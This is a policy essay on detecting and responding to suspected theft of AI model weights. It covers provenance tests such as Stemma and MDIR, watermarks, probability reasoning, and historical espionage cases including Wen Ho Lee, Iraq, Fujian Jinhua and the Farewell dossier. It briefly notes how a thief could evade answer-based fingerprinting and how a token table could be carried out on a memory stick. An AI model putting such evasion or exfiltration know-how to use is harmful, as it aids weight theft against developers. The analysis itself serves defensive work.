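Investigators who can't see the weights can still query the model. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for unusual mistakes that the suspect model shares with the original. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they pick 40 that the original confidently gets wrong and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. They put each question to the suspect four times, with the options in a different order, and count how many of the 160 answers match the original's.

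In one example, a model derived from the original matched the original's answers on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched them on 10. With randomly picked questions, the gap narrowed to 32 versus 21.

The next table shows the share of related models that each test caught while wrongly matching 1% of unrelated ones. The results for tests that need the weights come from Zhang and Goldstein, and the results for tests that need only answers come from Zhang and colleagues. The two sources used different collections of models, so their results are not strictly comparable.

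| Test | What investigators need | Related models caught |
|---|---|---|
| MDIR | Weights | 100% |
| The test used on Pangu | Weights | 99% |
| Three other tests | Weights | 37% to 94% |
| Stemma | Answers | 88% |
| Four other tests | Answers | 7% to 19% |

The older answer-based tests did badly partly because the models received the questions in different formats. When every model got the same plain format, the best of the four tests caught 82%, against 90% for Stemma.

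Stemma's false-positive rate is also less certain than it looks. The collection had 672 unrelated pairs, so a 1% rate means only six or seven mistakes. No one in the study tried to evade the test, either. Most of the questions come from a public exam, so a thief could train the stolen model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions and warn against accusing anyone on the basis of Stemma alone.

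A developer can also plant a fingerprint in advance. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports a planted pattern that investigators found in all 57 tests on altered models. The pattern also survived distillation from 1,000 answers, even when only 5% of them concerned the subject in which the developer had planted it. Five other methods failed after distillation.

A pattern that survives distillation can help a developer catch every kind of copying, but it can't show that somebody took the weights. A pattern that distillation destroys would be better evidence of that, because finding it in a rival's model would suggest that the weights themselves were copied.

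### From a match to a probability of theft

Suppose officials can query a rival's model and Stemma finds a match. If they started with the 30% suspicion of theft from the earlier worked example, and theft is the only way the models could be related, the chance of a correct match is 0.3 × 0.878 = 0.263 and the chance of a false match is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. After a match, the probability of theft is 0.263 / 0.270, or about 97%, well above the 81.25% that justified a targeted response in that example.

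But the rival might have distilled the model instead, as American agencies say six Chinese companies have done. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rival stole the weights, a 40% chance that it only distilled the model, and a 30% chance that it did neither. The probability of theft given a match then depends on how often a distilled model also produces a match.

| Share of distilled models that match | Probability of theft after a match |
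|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 88% | 43% |

Officials could justify the targeted response only if fewer than about one in seven distilled models produced a match. Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as related to the original, so their test is meant to detect distilled models too. A match in the answers would then be strong evidence of copying but weak evidence that the rival stole the weights.

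The more models investigators test, the more likely they are to find a false match. If they compare an American model with 100 unrelated ones, a test with a 1% false-positive rate will produce one false match on average. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some methods pick the most similar candidate. These methods would pick a candidate even if the real thief was not on the list.

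### A copy that nobody outside can examine

A state that kept a stolen model secret would not publish its weights or let outsiders query it. Many tests depend on much better access. For example, *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove ownership of a stolen image-generating model, in which a judge examines the weights of both models. A court might order a company to hand over its weights, but it could not enforce that order against a foreign intelligence service.

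Outsiders might still notice that the rival could suddenly do more, such as find many more software flaws, but that would be poor evidence of theft. The rival might have distilled an American model, trained on much of the same data, or made the same advance by itself. Even close similarity in wording proves little. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origins often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

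Officials would therefore have to rely on logs from the break-in, intercepted messages and human sources. Logs may show which files somebody copied and when, but not whether the copy works or who has it now. Engineers might talk about "running Claude" in an intercepted message when they mean a reseller's account or a model trained on Claude's answers. An agent inside the laboratory could know whether his colleagues had loaded American weights or trained their own, but he might be repeating a rumour or telling his handlers what they want to hear. It is also much harder to measure how often such sources are wrong, because no intelligence service can test an agent the way Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma, on 770 pairs of models whose origins they knew.

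An agent could, however, make the technical tests possible again. Stemma needs only 160 answers, which he might collect in a few minutes at a keyboard. A piece of the weights would be better, because it could rule out distillation. MDIR can often find a match from the token table alone. The table for a model with 150,000 tokens and 8,000 channels would be about 2.4 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick, while the whole model might take up terabytes.

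A developer can plant a watermark in its weights to help trace a stolen copy. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that this takes few resources and is reasonably robust. If the developer marked each internal copy differently, the mark might also show where the thief got in. But investigators need part of the stolen copy to find the mark, so they can't rely on it to discover the theft in the first place.

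### When no matching model appears

Some people have treated the absence of a matching model as evidence that nobody stole one. Gladstone AI, a company that advises American agencies, interviewed people at leading AI developers about security. According to The Washington Times (2024), one interviewee said a security official at an unnamed laboratory had dismissed concerns about Chinese theft because no model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared in China. The newspaper got the story third-hand, so the official may have put the argument more carefully. Gladstone's founders objected that a state would hardly show off what it had stolen.

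To put numbers on their objection, suppose the official thought there was a 30% chance of theft, and that a thief would release a recognisable model in only 10% of cases. If no such model appeared, the probability of theft would fall only to 0.27 / 0.97, or about 28%. He would have to believe that a thief would almost always release one to be as reassured as he apparently was. That might be true of a company trying to attract customers, but an intelligence service using the model to break into computers has a strong reason to hide it.

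The same reasoning would also produce false alarms. An official who in 2024 took the lack of a similar Chinese model as proof of innocence would now have to take Kimi K3.1 Pro as a sign of theft, because it is only about three months behind the best public models. Distillation and China's own research could also explain how close it is.

A source's silence is stronger evidence that no theft occurred if the source would probably have heard about one, as an agent in the rival's programme would. In the earlier worked example, silence from a source that caught 80% of thefts cut the probability of theft from 30% to about 9%. Public rankings of AI models can't provide similar reassurance, because a state decides which of its models to enter.

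## Acting on wrong or unproven intelligence: the W-88 warhead, Iraq and Fujian Jinhua

Officials who suspect that a rival holds stolen weights will probably have to rely on an agent's report or a captured document. American officials have acted on such evidence before. In the 1990s they were right that China had secret information about the W-88 nuclear warhead but spent years pursuing the wrong explanation of how it got out. In 2002 they wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In 2018 they cut the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua off from American equipment over stolen memory-chip designs, and in 2024 a judge acquitted the company.

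### An American warhead in a Chinese document

The W-88 warhead is carried by missiles on American Trident submarines. According to the Arms Control Association, it is about 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb but fits inside a cone less than six feet tall and 22 inches across at the base. China's warheads were much bulkier, and China wanted small ones for missiles it could move and hide.

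Chinese nuclear tests in the early 1990s made some American analysts suspect that China had learned from American designs. In 1995 a volunteer approached the CIA outside China and handed over a secret Chinese document from 1988. It contained design information about the W-88 and technical information about five other American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the volunteer. American experts could still compare the document with the real design, and they found that it contained classified information. An AI developer could check a piece of its stolen weights in the same way, whoever delivered it.

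In April 1999 the director of central intelligence published the main findings of an assessment of the damage from Chinese espionage. A panel of outside experts had reviewed the assessment. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), the assessors separated what they knew from what they didn't know, what they could not know, what they judged from evidence and what they were guessing from experience. They concluded that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons by helping its designers avoid less promising approaches. But China had also learned from conferences, publications, declassified documents and its own research, and the assessors could not determine how much each had contributed.

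The assessors also found that the spying had not led to "any apparent modernization" of China's deployed nuclear force. China was thought to have obtained the W-88 information between 1984 and 1988, so at least ten years had passed without a visible result. That was somewhat reassuring, but less so about the future, because China was developing new missiles and the assessors thought the information could help it put several warheads on one of them. Building something around a stolen AI model would not take a thief ten years.

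A House committee led by Christopher Cox drew stronger conclusions, reporting in May 1999 that China had stolen information on seven warheads and now had design information "on a par with our own". The Stanford physicist W. K. H. Panofsky replied that the committee had largely failed to support its allegations. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board agreed with the CIA's assessment, rejecting both the view that China had learned very little and the view that it had nearly duplicated the W-88. Four years after officials confirmed that China possessed the information, they still could not say how much difference it had made.

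### How the inquiry settled on Wen Ho Lee

The search for the leak went wrong before the FBI opened its full investigation. In 1995 the Department of Energy, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, asked a panel of weapons designers and intelligence analysts to study the evidence. In a two-page summary dated 8 September, the panel found that China had obtained some classified information but might have made its advances by itself. The panel's members believed that the W-88 information had circulated widely among the people and organisations that built American nuclear weapons.

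The FBI never received the summary. According to *The Predicate*, a chapter of a later Justice Department review, officials from the Energy Department's intelligence office briefed the FBI instead, with no weapons designer present. They misstated the panel's conclusions, and the FBI spent years "investigating the wrong crime". The FBI could have caught the mistake, because one of its agents had reported in August 1995 that the panel's members disagreed, and it had been invited to take part in the Energy Department's review but declined.

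The Energy Department then ran its own search for a suspect, looking for people who had worked on the warhead and had also travelled to China or met Chinese scientists. Another chapter, *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, describes how successive edits turned a broad list of possible suspects into what the reviewers called a virtual indictment of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, and his wife Sylvia. The FBI received the department's report on 28 May 1996 and opened a full investigation of the couple two days later. Nobody at the bureau questioned the report's conclusion until December 1998.

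The reviewers thought Lee had deserved investigation, but not as the only suspect. They found no evidence that he was selected because of racial bias, although members of Congress and others worried about racial profiling. When the FBI widened its search in 1999, it reportedly traced errors in the Chinese document to an organisation that helped assemble the weapons. The candidates included Sandia National Laboratories, its operator Lockheed Martin, and the Navy. By October 2000 the investigation had shifted towards the Pentagon and its contractors. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee said in May 2001 that nobody yet knew how China had obtained the information or from whom.

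Lee went to jail over a separate matter, after investigators discovered that he had copied large numbers of weapons files to portable tapes, seven of which were missing. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling the information, but not with giving it to anyone. A judge denied him bail, and his jailers kept him in solitary confinement, for a time in shackles. The case weakened in August 2000, when the weapons expert John Richter testified that 99% of the information was publicly available and an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee.

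On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to a single count, for keeping a tape outside the secure part of the laboratory without permission. The court sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000). ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reported that Judge James Parker apologised to Lee for the "unfair manner" in which the executive branch had held him.

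Investigators of a weights theft could make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 people could have taken a model, and 50 of them have ties to China. Even if those ties make a person five times as likely to be the thief, the chance that the thief is among the 50 is only 250 / 1,200, or about 21%. An inquiry that looked only at them would probably miss the thief, and each of the 50 would have less than a 0.5% chance of being guilty. These numbers are invented, but the real list would also be long, because it would include staff at the developer, its cloud providers and its contractors. Investigators would also have to consider hackers who needed no insider.

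Some of the best responses to the W-88 leak did not depend on finding the culprit. The Energy Department increased its counterintelligence budget from $7.6 million in 1998 to $15.6 million in 1999 and asked for twice as much again. In April 1999 it stopped work on the computers that held nuclear weapons secrets while it improved their security. But some people worried that the tense atmosphere was hurting the laboratories' scientific work.

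### Why a rival might advertise its theft

If Chinese intelligence sent the volunteer in 1995, it chose to show the Americans what China had. The Congressional Research Service lists several possible reasons. China may have wanted to build the volunteer's credibility, perhaps so the CIA would believe him later. It may have wanted to make its nuclear weapons look more advanced, so that the United States would hesitate to intervene in a regional crisis. It could also have hoped to set off a disruptive spy hunt, or to bring Chinese students home by making Americans suspicious of them.

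None of these explanations is certain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* suggested the disclosure could have been a "colossal misjudgment", since it alerted the United States to years of spying. Another country might have planted the document, or the volunteer might simply have wanted money. A hunt for spies followed and badly disrupted Los Alamos, but that doesn't show that China intended it.

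A state that had stolen an AI model might have similar motives for revealing the theft. It might want to discourage its rival from racing ahead, make the developer withdraw a profitable model, or turn the developer against its Chinese-born researchers. A state that had stolen nothing could falsely claim a theft for the same reasons.

Investigators could test such a story by asking the source for a randomly chosen part of the weights. A source who could supply any part they asked for would probably have access to the whole file, whereas a few prepared samples might have come from a much smaller leak. The test would work even if the rival's intelligence service was directing the source, because nobody can invent billions of numbers that match the original. It would not show whether the rival was running the model, or whether the service had timed the disclosure to provoke a particular reaction.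 Officials would therefore have to ask separately who would benefit from the response they were considering.

### Weapons that Iraq did not have

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress they had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Their national intelligence estimate, written in under three weeks, put Iraq's probable stock of chemical agents at between 100 and 500 tonnes. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. Investigators who then searched the country found no such stocks and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

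A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

The claim about biological weapons rested almost entirely on one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. The Germans did not let American intelligence officers question him, but they passed on what he said, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency turned it into about 100 reports. When satellite pictures showed a wall across a route that Curveball said the laboratories used, analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception. CIA officers first questioned him in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and the agency soon decided that he had made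 up his story. In 2011 he publicly admitted that he had lied.

Other sources seemed to support Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but his claims still appeared in the October estimate.

False corroboration is dangerous because officials who didn't know that two reports came from the same source could cross the threshold for a targeted response by mistake. In the earlier worked example, one alarm raised the probability of a theft to 77%, short of that threshold. A second alarm from an independent source of the same quality would raise it to 96%. But if both reports came from the same person by different routes, the probability would still be 77%.

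Hiding a source's identity from the people who use a report protects the source, but it might also make it harder to notice that several reports repeat the same rumour. An AI developer, the FBI and the NSA could each receive the rumour and believe that the other two had confirmed it. Somebody with access to all three files would have to check for a shared source before officials acted.

The commission also blamed old assumptions about Iraq. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that its nuclear programme was further along than American analysts had thought. The analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again. They accepted evidence that fitted their theory, discounted evidence against it, and in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. They were also misled by satellite images, which seemed to show more activity at suspected chemical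 sites partly because the United States was photographing those sites more often.

A policy of assuming theft could lead to the same error if analysts treat the planning assumption as a finding. A developer that assumes theft will search its logs harder and question more staff, so it will find more oddities, as happened with the satellites, even if nobody has taken anything. To guard against this, analysts could record their estimate of the probability of theft separately from the planning assumption, and compare the number of oddities found with the effort spent looking.

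They could also decide in advance what evidence would make them less suspicious. A lack of visible signs may lower the probability of theft only slightly, but it should never raise it. If analysts treat that lack as a sign of skilful concealment, their theory becomes impossible to disprove.

### Cutting off Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company that planned to mass-produce DRAM, the memory chips in computers and phones. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC agreed to develop the technology for Jinhua and hired engineers from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the only large American maker of DRAM. Some brought Micron's confidential files with them. Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in December 2017.

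On 29 October 2018 the US Commerce Department announced it was putting Jinhua on the Entity List, which meant American companies would need a licence to sell it equipment. Three days later the Justice Department made public an indictment of Jinhua, UMC and three individuals. Jinhua's factory needed American machines and the engineers who installed and maintained them. The engineers left, UMC suspended its work on the project, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled.

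The United States had stopped Jinhua from using the designs before any American court had ruled on the theft. The Commerce Department did not need to prove the theft. It justified the listing by citing the threat that Jinhua's production posed to American companies supplying memory chips for military systems, and noted that the technology probably came from the United States.

UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and in February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case. The acquittal came five years and four months after the listing, which stayed in place. By then Jinhua had lost the years in which it had hoped to establish itself in the market.

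The acquittal doesn't prove that the listing was a mistake, because prosecutors had to establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while the Commerce Department acted on a lower standard because it was trying to prevent future harm. UMC's plea also confirmed that somebody had stolen Micron's secrets, though it remained unproven whether Jinhua had knowingly taken part. That question mattered a great deal if the aim was to punish Jinhua, but little if the aim was to keep the stolen designs out of production, since Jinhua would have used them in its factory either way.

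Governments could apply the same distinction to stolen weights. Suppose a Chinese intelligence service stole a model and gave it to a company that believed it had bought a legitimate licence. Cutting off the company's access to advanced chips could still limit how widely it ran the model, but fining its managers or charging them with theft would be unjust.

However, cutting off chips would probably hinder a rival with a stolen model less than cutting off supplies hindered Jinhua. A memory factory needs constant maintenance and a steady supply of parts, and Jinhua had not yet begun mass production. A company that already owns enough chips can load a stolen model and run it for years. If it rents computing power from data centres abroad, their owners can end the service. Officials would therefore need to know where the rival was running the copy to judge whether a cut-off would hinder it.

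Senators Byron Dorgan and Arlen Specter proposed something similar in September 1999, after the W-88 leak. They argued that China might not be able to do much with the stolen designs if it could not test new warheads, so the Senate should approve a treaty banning nuclear tests. The treaty would have restrained China without anyone having to find out who had leaked the information. The Senate rejected it the following month, 51 to 48, with opponents citing its effect on American security.

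### Ranking responses by how easily they can be undone

Any of these mistakes could happen again, so a government should ask how much of its response to a reported theft it could undo if the report turned out to be false. The next table ranks the main responses from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Response | What a government or developer could undo | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software and guarding the next model | Nothing needs undoing | The money and staff time |
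| Limiting a suspect's access to weights | Restore access | Lost work and some lost trust |
| Withdrawing a model version | Put it back into service | Customers who have moved elsewhere |
| Restricting chips or computing power | Lift the restriction | The target's lost time, and its new suppliers |
| Public accusation or criminal charges | Withdraw them | Damage to reputations, and time in jail |
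| Skipping safety tests to go faster | Resume testing | Accidents, and the rival's decision to speed up too |
| Sabotage | Stop further attacks | Damage already done, and any retaliation |
| Bombing a data centre | Almost nothing | Deaths, and perhaps a war |

The order is a matter of judgement, and a response's place in it can change with the details. A quiet six-month export restriction is easier to undo than one that bankrupts a company. Sabotage would rank higher if it only slowed a computer for a week and nobody noticed, but sabotage is supposed to work as a deterrent, which requires the rival to notice it.

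A government needs less proof for a response it can reverse. In the worked example, the targeted response was worthwhile only if the probability of theft was above 81%, because it saved only 15 against a guilty rival and lost an extra 65 against an innocent one. That threshold falls if the government expects to undo part of the extra loss.

| Share of the extra loss the government can expect to undo | Probability of theft needed |
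|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| 25% | 76% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 80% | 46% |

After the alarm raised the probability of theft to 77%, the government could justify the response if it expected to undo at least 21% of the extra loss.

But a government can undo a mistake only if it discovers it. If it could reverse 80% of the extra loss after learning that the rival was innocent, but had only an even chance of learning this, it could expect to undo just 40%. The threshold would then be 72% instead of 46%. American officials discovered their mistake about Iraq because they could search the country after invading it. The misunderstanding behind the W-88 investigation lasted more than three years inside the government's own files. A false belief that a Chinese laboratory held stolen weights could last indefinitely, since the laboratory would deny having them whether or not it did, and could hardly prove that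 it had no hidden copy.

A government could reduce this problem by giving each measure an expiry date and requiring fresh evidence to renew it. For stolen weights, the date could depend on how long the model will stay useful. If a newer public model would overtake the stolen one within six months, a restriction aimed only at that theft would have little purpose afterwards. Officials should also ask analysts who did not write the original report to review it. The FBI might have noticed its mistake much sooner if somebody had compared its briefing with the weapons designers' two pages.

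Milder measures also tend to be less effective. A thief who expects a restriction to end in six months may wait. If making the response 80% reversible also reduced its benefit against a guilty rival from 15 to 5, the threshold would be 72%, again far above 46%. The government would then gain much less from its caution than the previous table suggests.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Officials who want to act early can fairly reply that waiting for proof also does damage. If the United States had waited for a verdict before restricting Jinhua, the company would have had more than five years to produce chips. A stolen AI model would be obsolete long before a trial ended.

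The Wen Ho Lee case also supports this reply. The FBI at first insisted that Lee keep his access to classified information so that he would not realise he was under investigation. In August 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told the Energy Department that the investigation was no longer a reason to leave him in place. The department did not remove him from the weapons design division until December 1998. The Attorney General's Review Team found that throughout this time Lee could enter a vault holding 50,000 classified documents. In 1997 he made a tape that the team called one of the most significant downloads of nuclear weapons secrets.

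Nobody has shown that the tape reached a foreign government, and Lee said he had made his tapes as backups. But the government had left Lee with unmonitored access to more secrets while it suspected him of nuclear espionage. It should have moved him to other work sooner, since it could have moved him back if he was cleared. It was then too quick to hold him in solitary confinement for a lesser offence, a step it could not easily reverse.

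A developer that suspects an employee of leaking weights could avoid both errors by restricting access for everyone in a similar position and giving an ordinary reason, such as a security upgrade. This would protect the weights without singling anyone out or alerting the suspect. Some innocent researchers would lose a few weeks of work, but that is a small loss if even one person in the group might be copying the next model.

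## The Farewell dossier and the cost of using a secret source

A developer can tighten access to its weights and call the change a security upgrade. But a government that learned of a theft from an agent inside the rival's laboratory has to be more careful, because any change in its behavior might alert the rival that it has an informant. France and the United States faced this problem in 1981, when a KGB officer began handing over Soviet records of stolen Western technology.

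### An officer who knew the shopping list

Vladimir Vetrov was an engineer in Directorate T, the part of the KGB that collected foreign science and technology through a network of officers called Line X. According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), Vetrov was posted to Paris in 1965, where Jacques Prévost, a French electronics executive, later helped him hide a drunken car crash from his superiors. Back in Moscow, Vetrov evaluated what Line X officers around the world sent home. He grew disillusioned with Soviet life, and in 1980 he contacted Prévost and offered to spy for France.

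From the spring of 1981 to February 1982, Vetrov passed about 4,000 pages to the French by swapping shopping baskets with a French attaché's wife in a Moscow market. The French code-named him Farewell. According to Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier*, his papers named more than 200 Line X officers and contained over 100 leads on the people those officers had recruited. They also showed that Line X had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what Moscow had asked for.

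Gus Weiss, an economist on the White House's National Security Council staff, had suspected a coordinated Soviet effort to steal technology since the early 1970s. About a third of the 100 members of one Soviet farming delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing had put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples. But when Weiss and his colleagues asked intelligence officials to investigate, the officials said there was "no evidence" of a grand design.

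The United States was already protecting its technology before it received Vetrov's papers. President Nixon had restricted exports of powerful computers to communist countries in 1974, when Western intelligence did not yet know about the Line X network. Vetrov's papers added the names of the thieves and a list of what they still wanted.

### Selling flawed goods to the KGB

President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, and the French passed the papers to the CIA. Some American officials wanted to expel the Soviet officers, which was the usual response. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the CIA's director, that the United States instead supply the items on the list, altered to seem genuine on arrival and fail later.

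Weiss wrote that the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI did this with help from American companies. By his account, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and chemical plants and a tractor factory received faulty plans. The Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss also counted the Soviet space shuttle, which he called a rejected NASA design, among the results, but it is a weak example of sabotage because it flew successfully, without a crew, in 1988.

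Weiss was describing his own idea, and there is little independent evidence for his account. Sergei Kostin and Eric Raynaud, who interviewed Vetrov's wife, his mistress and several intelligence officers for a book on the case, also concluded that the CIA had leaked false data to the KGB. But they could not document the leak, according to a review in the CIA's *Intel Officers Bookshelf*.

If the operation happened as Weiss described, it used a secret source with little risk of exposing it. Soviet factories often broke down anyway, so a failed chip did not point to a spy. Oleson writes that when a factory broke down, the manager got the blame, and the KGB insisted it had supplied the best the West had. Weiss thought the scheme would work even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected.

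### Whether planted software blew up a pipeline

The best-known story about the operation came out in 2004, in a memoir by Thomas Reed, who had served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff. According to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, Reed wrote that Reagan approved the plan in January 1982 and that software with a hidden fault later caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline. Reed said the explosion was visible from space. The software supposedly ran the pumps and valves normally for a few months, then raised the pressure until the welds burst.

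In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, Vasily Pchelintsev called the claim that the CIA caused the explosion "rubbish". He had headed the KGB office in the Siberian region where it would probably have happened. He remembered an explosion near Tobolsk in April 1982, which a government commission had blamed on poor construction. Workers had laid a pipe in marshland without weights to hold it down or a bend to let it expand. It floated up and stretched on a warm day, then shrank and snapped in the cold night. The fire spread to a second pipeline 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt, and the city of Chelyabinsk went without gas for a day. Pchelintsev said the pipes did not supply Western Europe.

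Reed and Pchelintsev can hardly have been describing the same event. If Reagan approved the plan in January and the software worked for four or five months before failing, as Reed said, it could not have caused the April explosion that Pchelintsev described. Reed placed the explosion in the summer, but Pchelintsev knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

A former KGB officer had an obvious reason to deny that the CIA had fooled his service, but others have also questioned the explosion Reed described. The political scientist Thomas Rid, whom Oleson quotes, found no media reports from 1982 to confirm it and did not accept it as a proven case of sabotage by software. Schneier (2020), in *Story of Gus Weiss*, doubted that a massive explosion had happened. Weiss, who had good reason to claim such a success, mentioned the flawed turbines in his article but no explosion. On this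 evidence the story is more likely wrong than right, and it shouldn't count as proof that planted flaws can destroy a rival's equipment.

### What protected Vetrov and what ended the advantage

Vetrov's choice of contact gave him some protection. He went to the DST, a French counterespionage service, because he believed the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service. The DST did not normally work abroad, and the KGB in Moscow was not watching for it. The DST also chose an English code name so that the KGB would suspect the British or the Americans if it heard the name.

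Casey told only a few people about the sabotage plan. He kept it from Congress and from James Baker, the White House chief of staff, because he feared opponents might block or leak it. The allies also left the Line X officers in place while Vetrov was active. Expelling them together in 1981 would have led the KGB to look for someone with access to all their names, and few people had that access.

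These precautions were still working in February 1982, when Vetrov stabbed his mistress in a parked car and killed a man who had knocked on the window. A Soviet court sent him to prison for murder. He then wrote to his wife asking her to seek help from his French friends, and the KGB intercepted the letter. A mole had also given the KGB clues that its papers were reaching Washington, though Kostin and Raynaud could not establish when. Vetrov confessed to spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him, in 1983 according to Weiss and Oleson or in 1985 according to the CIA's review.

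Weiss had met Casey only weeks before Vetrov's arrest, so the sabotage operation can have done little to cause it. The Americans kept much of their advantage after losing Vetrov because they already had the list of what the Soviets needed. The list would have gone out of date as those needs changed, but the Soviet Union could not quickly fill its gaps in computing.

The allies largely ended the advantage themselves. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and other countries expelled about 150 more Line X officers over the following year. The KGB recalled another 200, according to Oleson. The expulsions and recalls crippled Soviet technology collection in Europe but also removed many of the people who might have bought more flawed goods. If Vetrov died in 1985, he was still alive in a Soviet prison when France expelled the officials.

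### Weighing the gain against the loss

The allies faced a decision that American military and intelligence officers call an intelligence gain/loss assessment. ReliaQuest, a security company, quotes an American military definition that compares the intelligence the attacker would lose by attacking a target with what the attack might gain. *JP 3-12*, the American doctrine on operations in cyberspace, also requires commanders to consider whether they could reach the same goal by other methods.

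Before acting on a secret report, officials need to estimate what the action would achieve, how much it would raise the chance of losing the source, and what the source's future reports would be worth. They also need to know whether they have a cover story, a believable explanation for the action that doesn't involve the source. As in Axelrod and Iliev's model, the action is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the added chance of losing the source times the value of its future reports.

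Suppose an agent reports that a rival is running stolen weights, and officials put the probability of theft at 90%. On the scale of the earlier worked example, hardening would leave an expected loss of 46, and a targeted response such as sanctions or sabotage would leave 39, a saving of 7. Suppose also that the agent's future reports are worth 40. The table compares four responses with silent hardening, using invented figures for the risk to the agent.

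| Response | Gain over silent hardening | Added chance of losing the agent, without and with a cover story | Net gain without a cover story | Net gain with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning to the developer | 6 | 10% / 5% | 2 | 4 |
| Sanctions | 7 | 40% / 10% | −9 | 3 |
| Sabotage | 7 | 50% / 20% | −13 | −1 |
| Public accusation | 5 | 80% / 40% | −27 | −11 |

Silent hardening is the baseline because it carries almost no risk of exposing the source if the developer was already improving its security. A developer that has assumed theft all along can easily explain new locks and log searches. If a developer had done nothing for a year and then rebuilt its network a week after the agent's report, the rival might wonder why.

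A private warning is the best option because it lets the developer find the hole the thief used without a public announcement. The warning need not mention the agent. An intelligence agency can write a tearline, a part of a report that officials have approved for wider release, asking the developer to examine the traffic from one data centre during one week. The NSA gave Microsoft a similar warning about the flaws that the NSA's own stolen tools exploited. The main danger is that the rival may also have a spy at the developer, so the agency should tell as few people there as it can.

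The warning might also let the government respond more strongly without exposing its agent. If the developer finds traces of the theft in its own logs, the government can cite those instead. The agencies that accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026 could similarly draw on the developers' records. However, the logs would have to support the whole accusation. They could show that files left a server, but if the government also said that engineers in a particular laboratory had loaded them, the rival could still suspect a source inside.

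Sanctions are easier to disguise than sabotage. A government could restrict chip exports to a whole group of companies for reasons it had already given in public, and the thief could not tell which reason mattered. But a broad rule might harm innocent companies, which would reduce the gain of 7.

The answer changes when the agent has little left to report. If his future reports were worth only 10 and the government had a cover story, sanctions would be worth slightly more than a private warning, 6 compared with 5.5, and even a public accusation would be worth 1. The allies were in this position after February 1982, when Vetrov could no longer send them anything.

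That reasoning is incomplete because an agent who can't report still has value. Expelling the officers Vetrov had named could still have got him killed. A government known for sacrificing its agents will also find it harder to recruit new ones. Pfaff and Ripley (2024) warn in *Unveiling Public Safety* that careless disclosure can deter both human sources and friendly foreign services. Mitterrand would have been less likely to share Vetrov's papers if he had expected the Americans to publish them.

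### Telling the world about Russia's invasion plans

In late 2021 and early 2022 the American government published intelligence about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine, including troop movements and staged attacks that the Kremlin might use as a pretext, according to CISAC's *Open Secrets*. Publishing is the option that does worst in the table. Jones (2026) writes in *Out of the Shadows* that American officials hoped to deter the invasion or at least disrupt it. President Biden also sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow in November 2021 to warn the Russians privately.

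Russia invaded anyway on 24 February 2022, but the disclosures reached the public before Russia's false explanations could take hold, and they helped the United States rally its allies and coordinate sanctions quickly. Pfaff and Ripley add that companies and allied governments used the warnings to plan evacuations, find other suppliers and strengthen their defences against hacking. It is hard to say how much of this came from publication, since the United States was also sharing secret intelligence with governments directly. Jones traces the American intelligence partnership with Ukraine to nearly a decade before the war.

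Officials tried to protect their sources by publishing conclusions without the raw reports behind them. But former American intelligence officials quoted by Pfaff and Ripley point out that an adversary can sometimes work backwards from a published claim to its source, then arrest the person or feed the source false information. Lawfare reported that requests to the office of the director of national intelligence to lower the classification of intelligence had risen from one or two a month to daily. Each release may be safe by itself, but an adversary can compare many of them and look for what they have in common.

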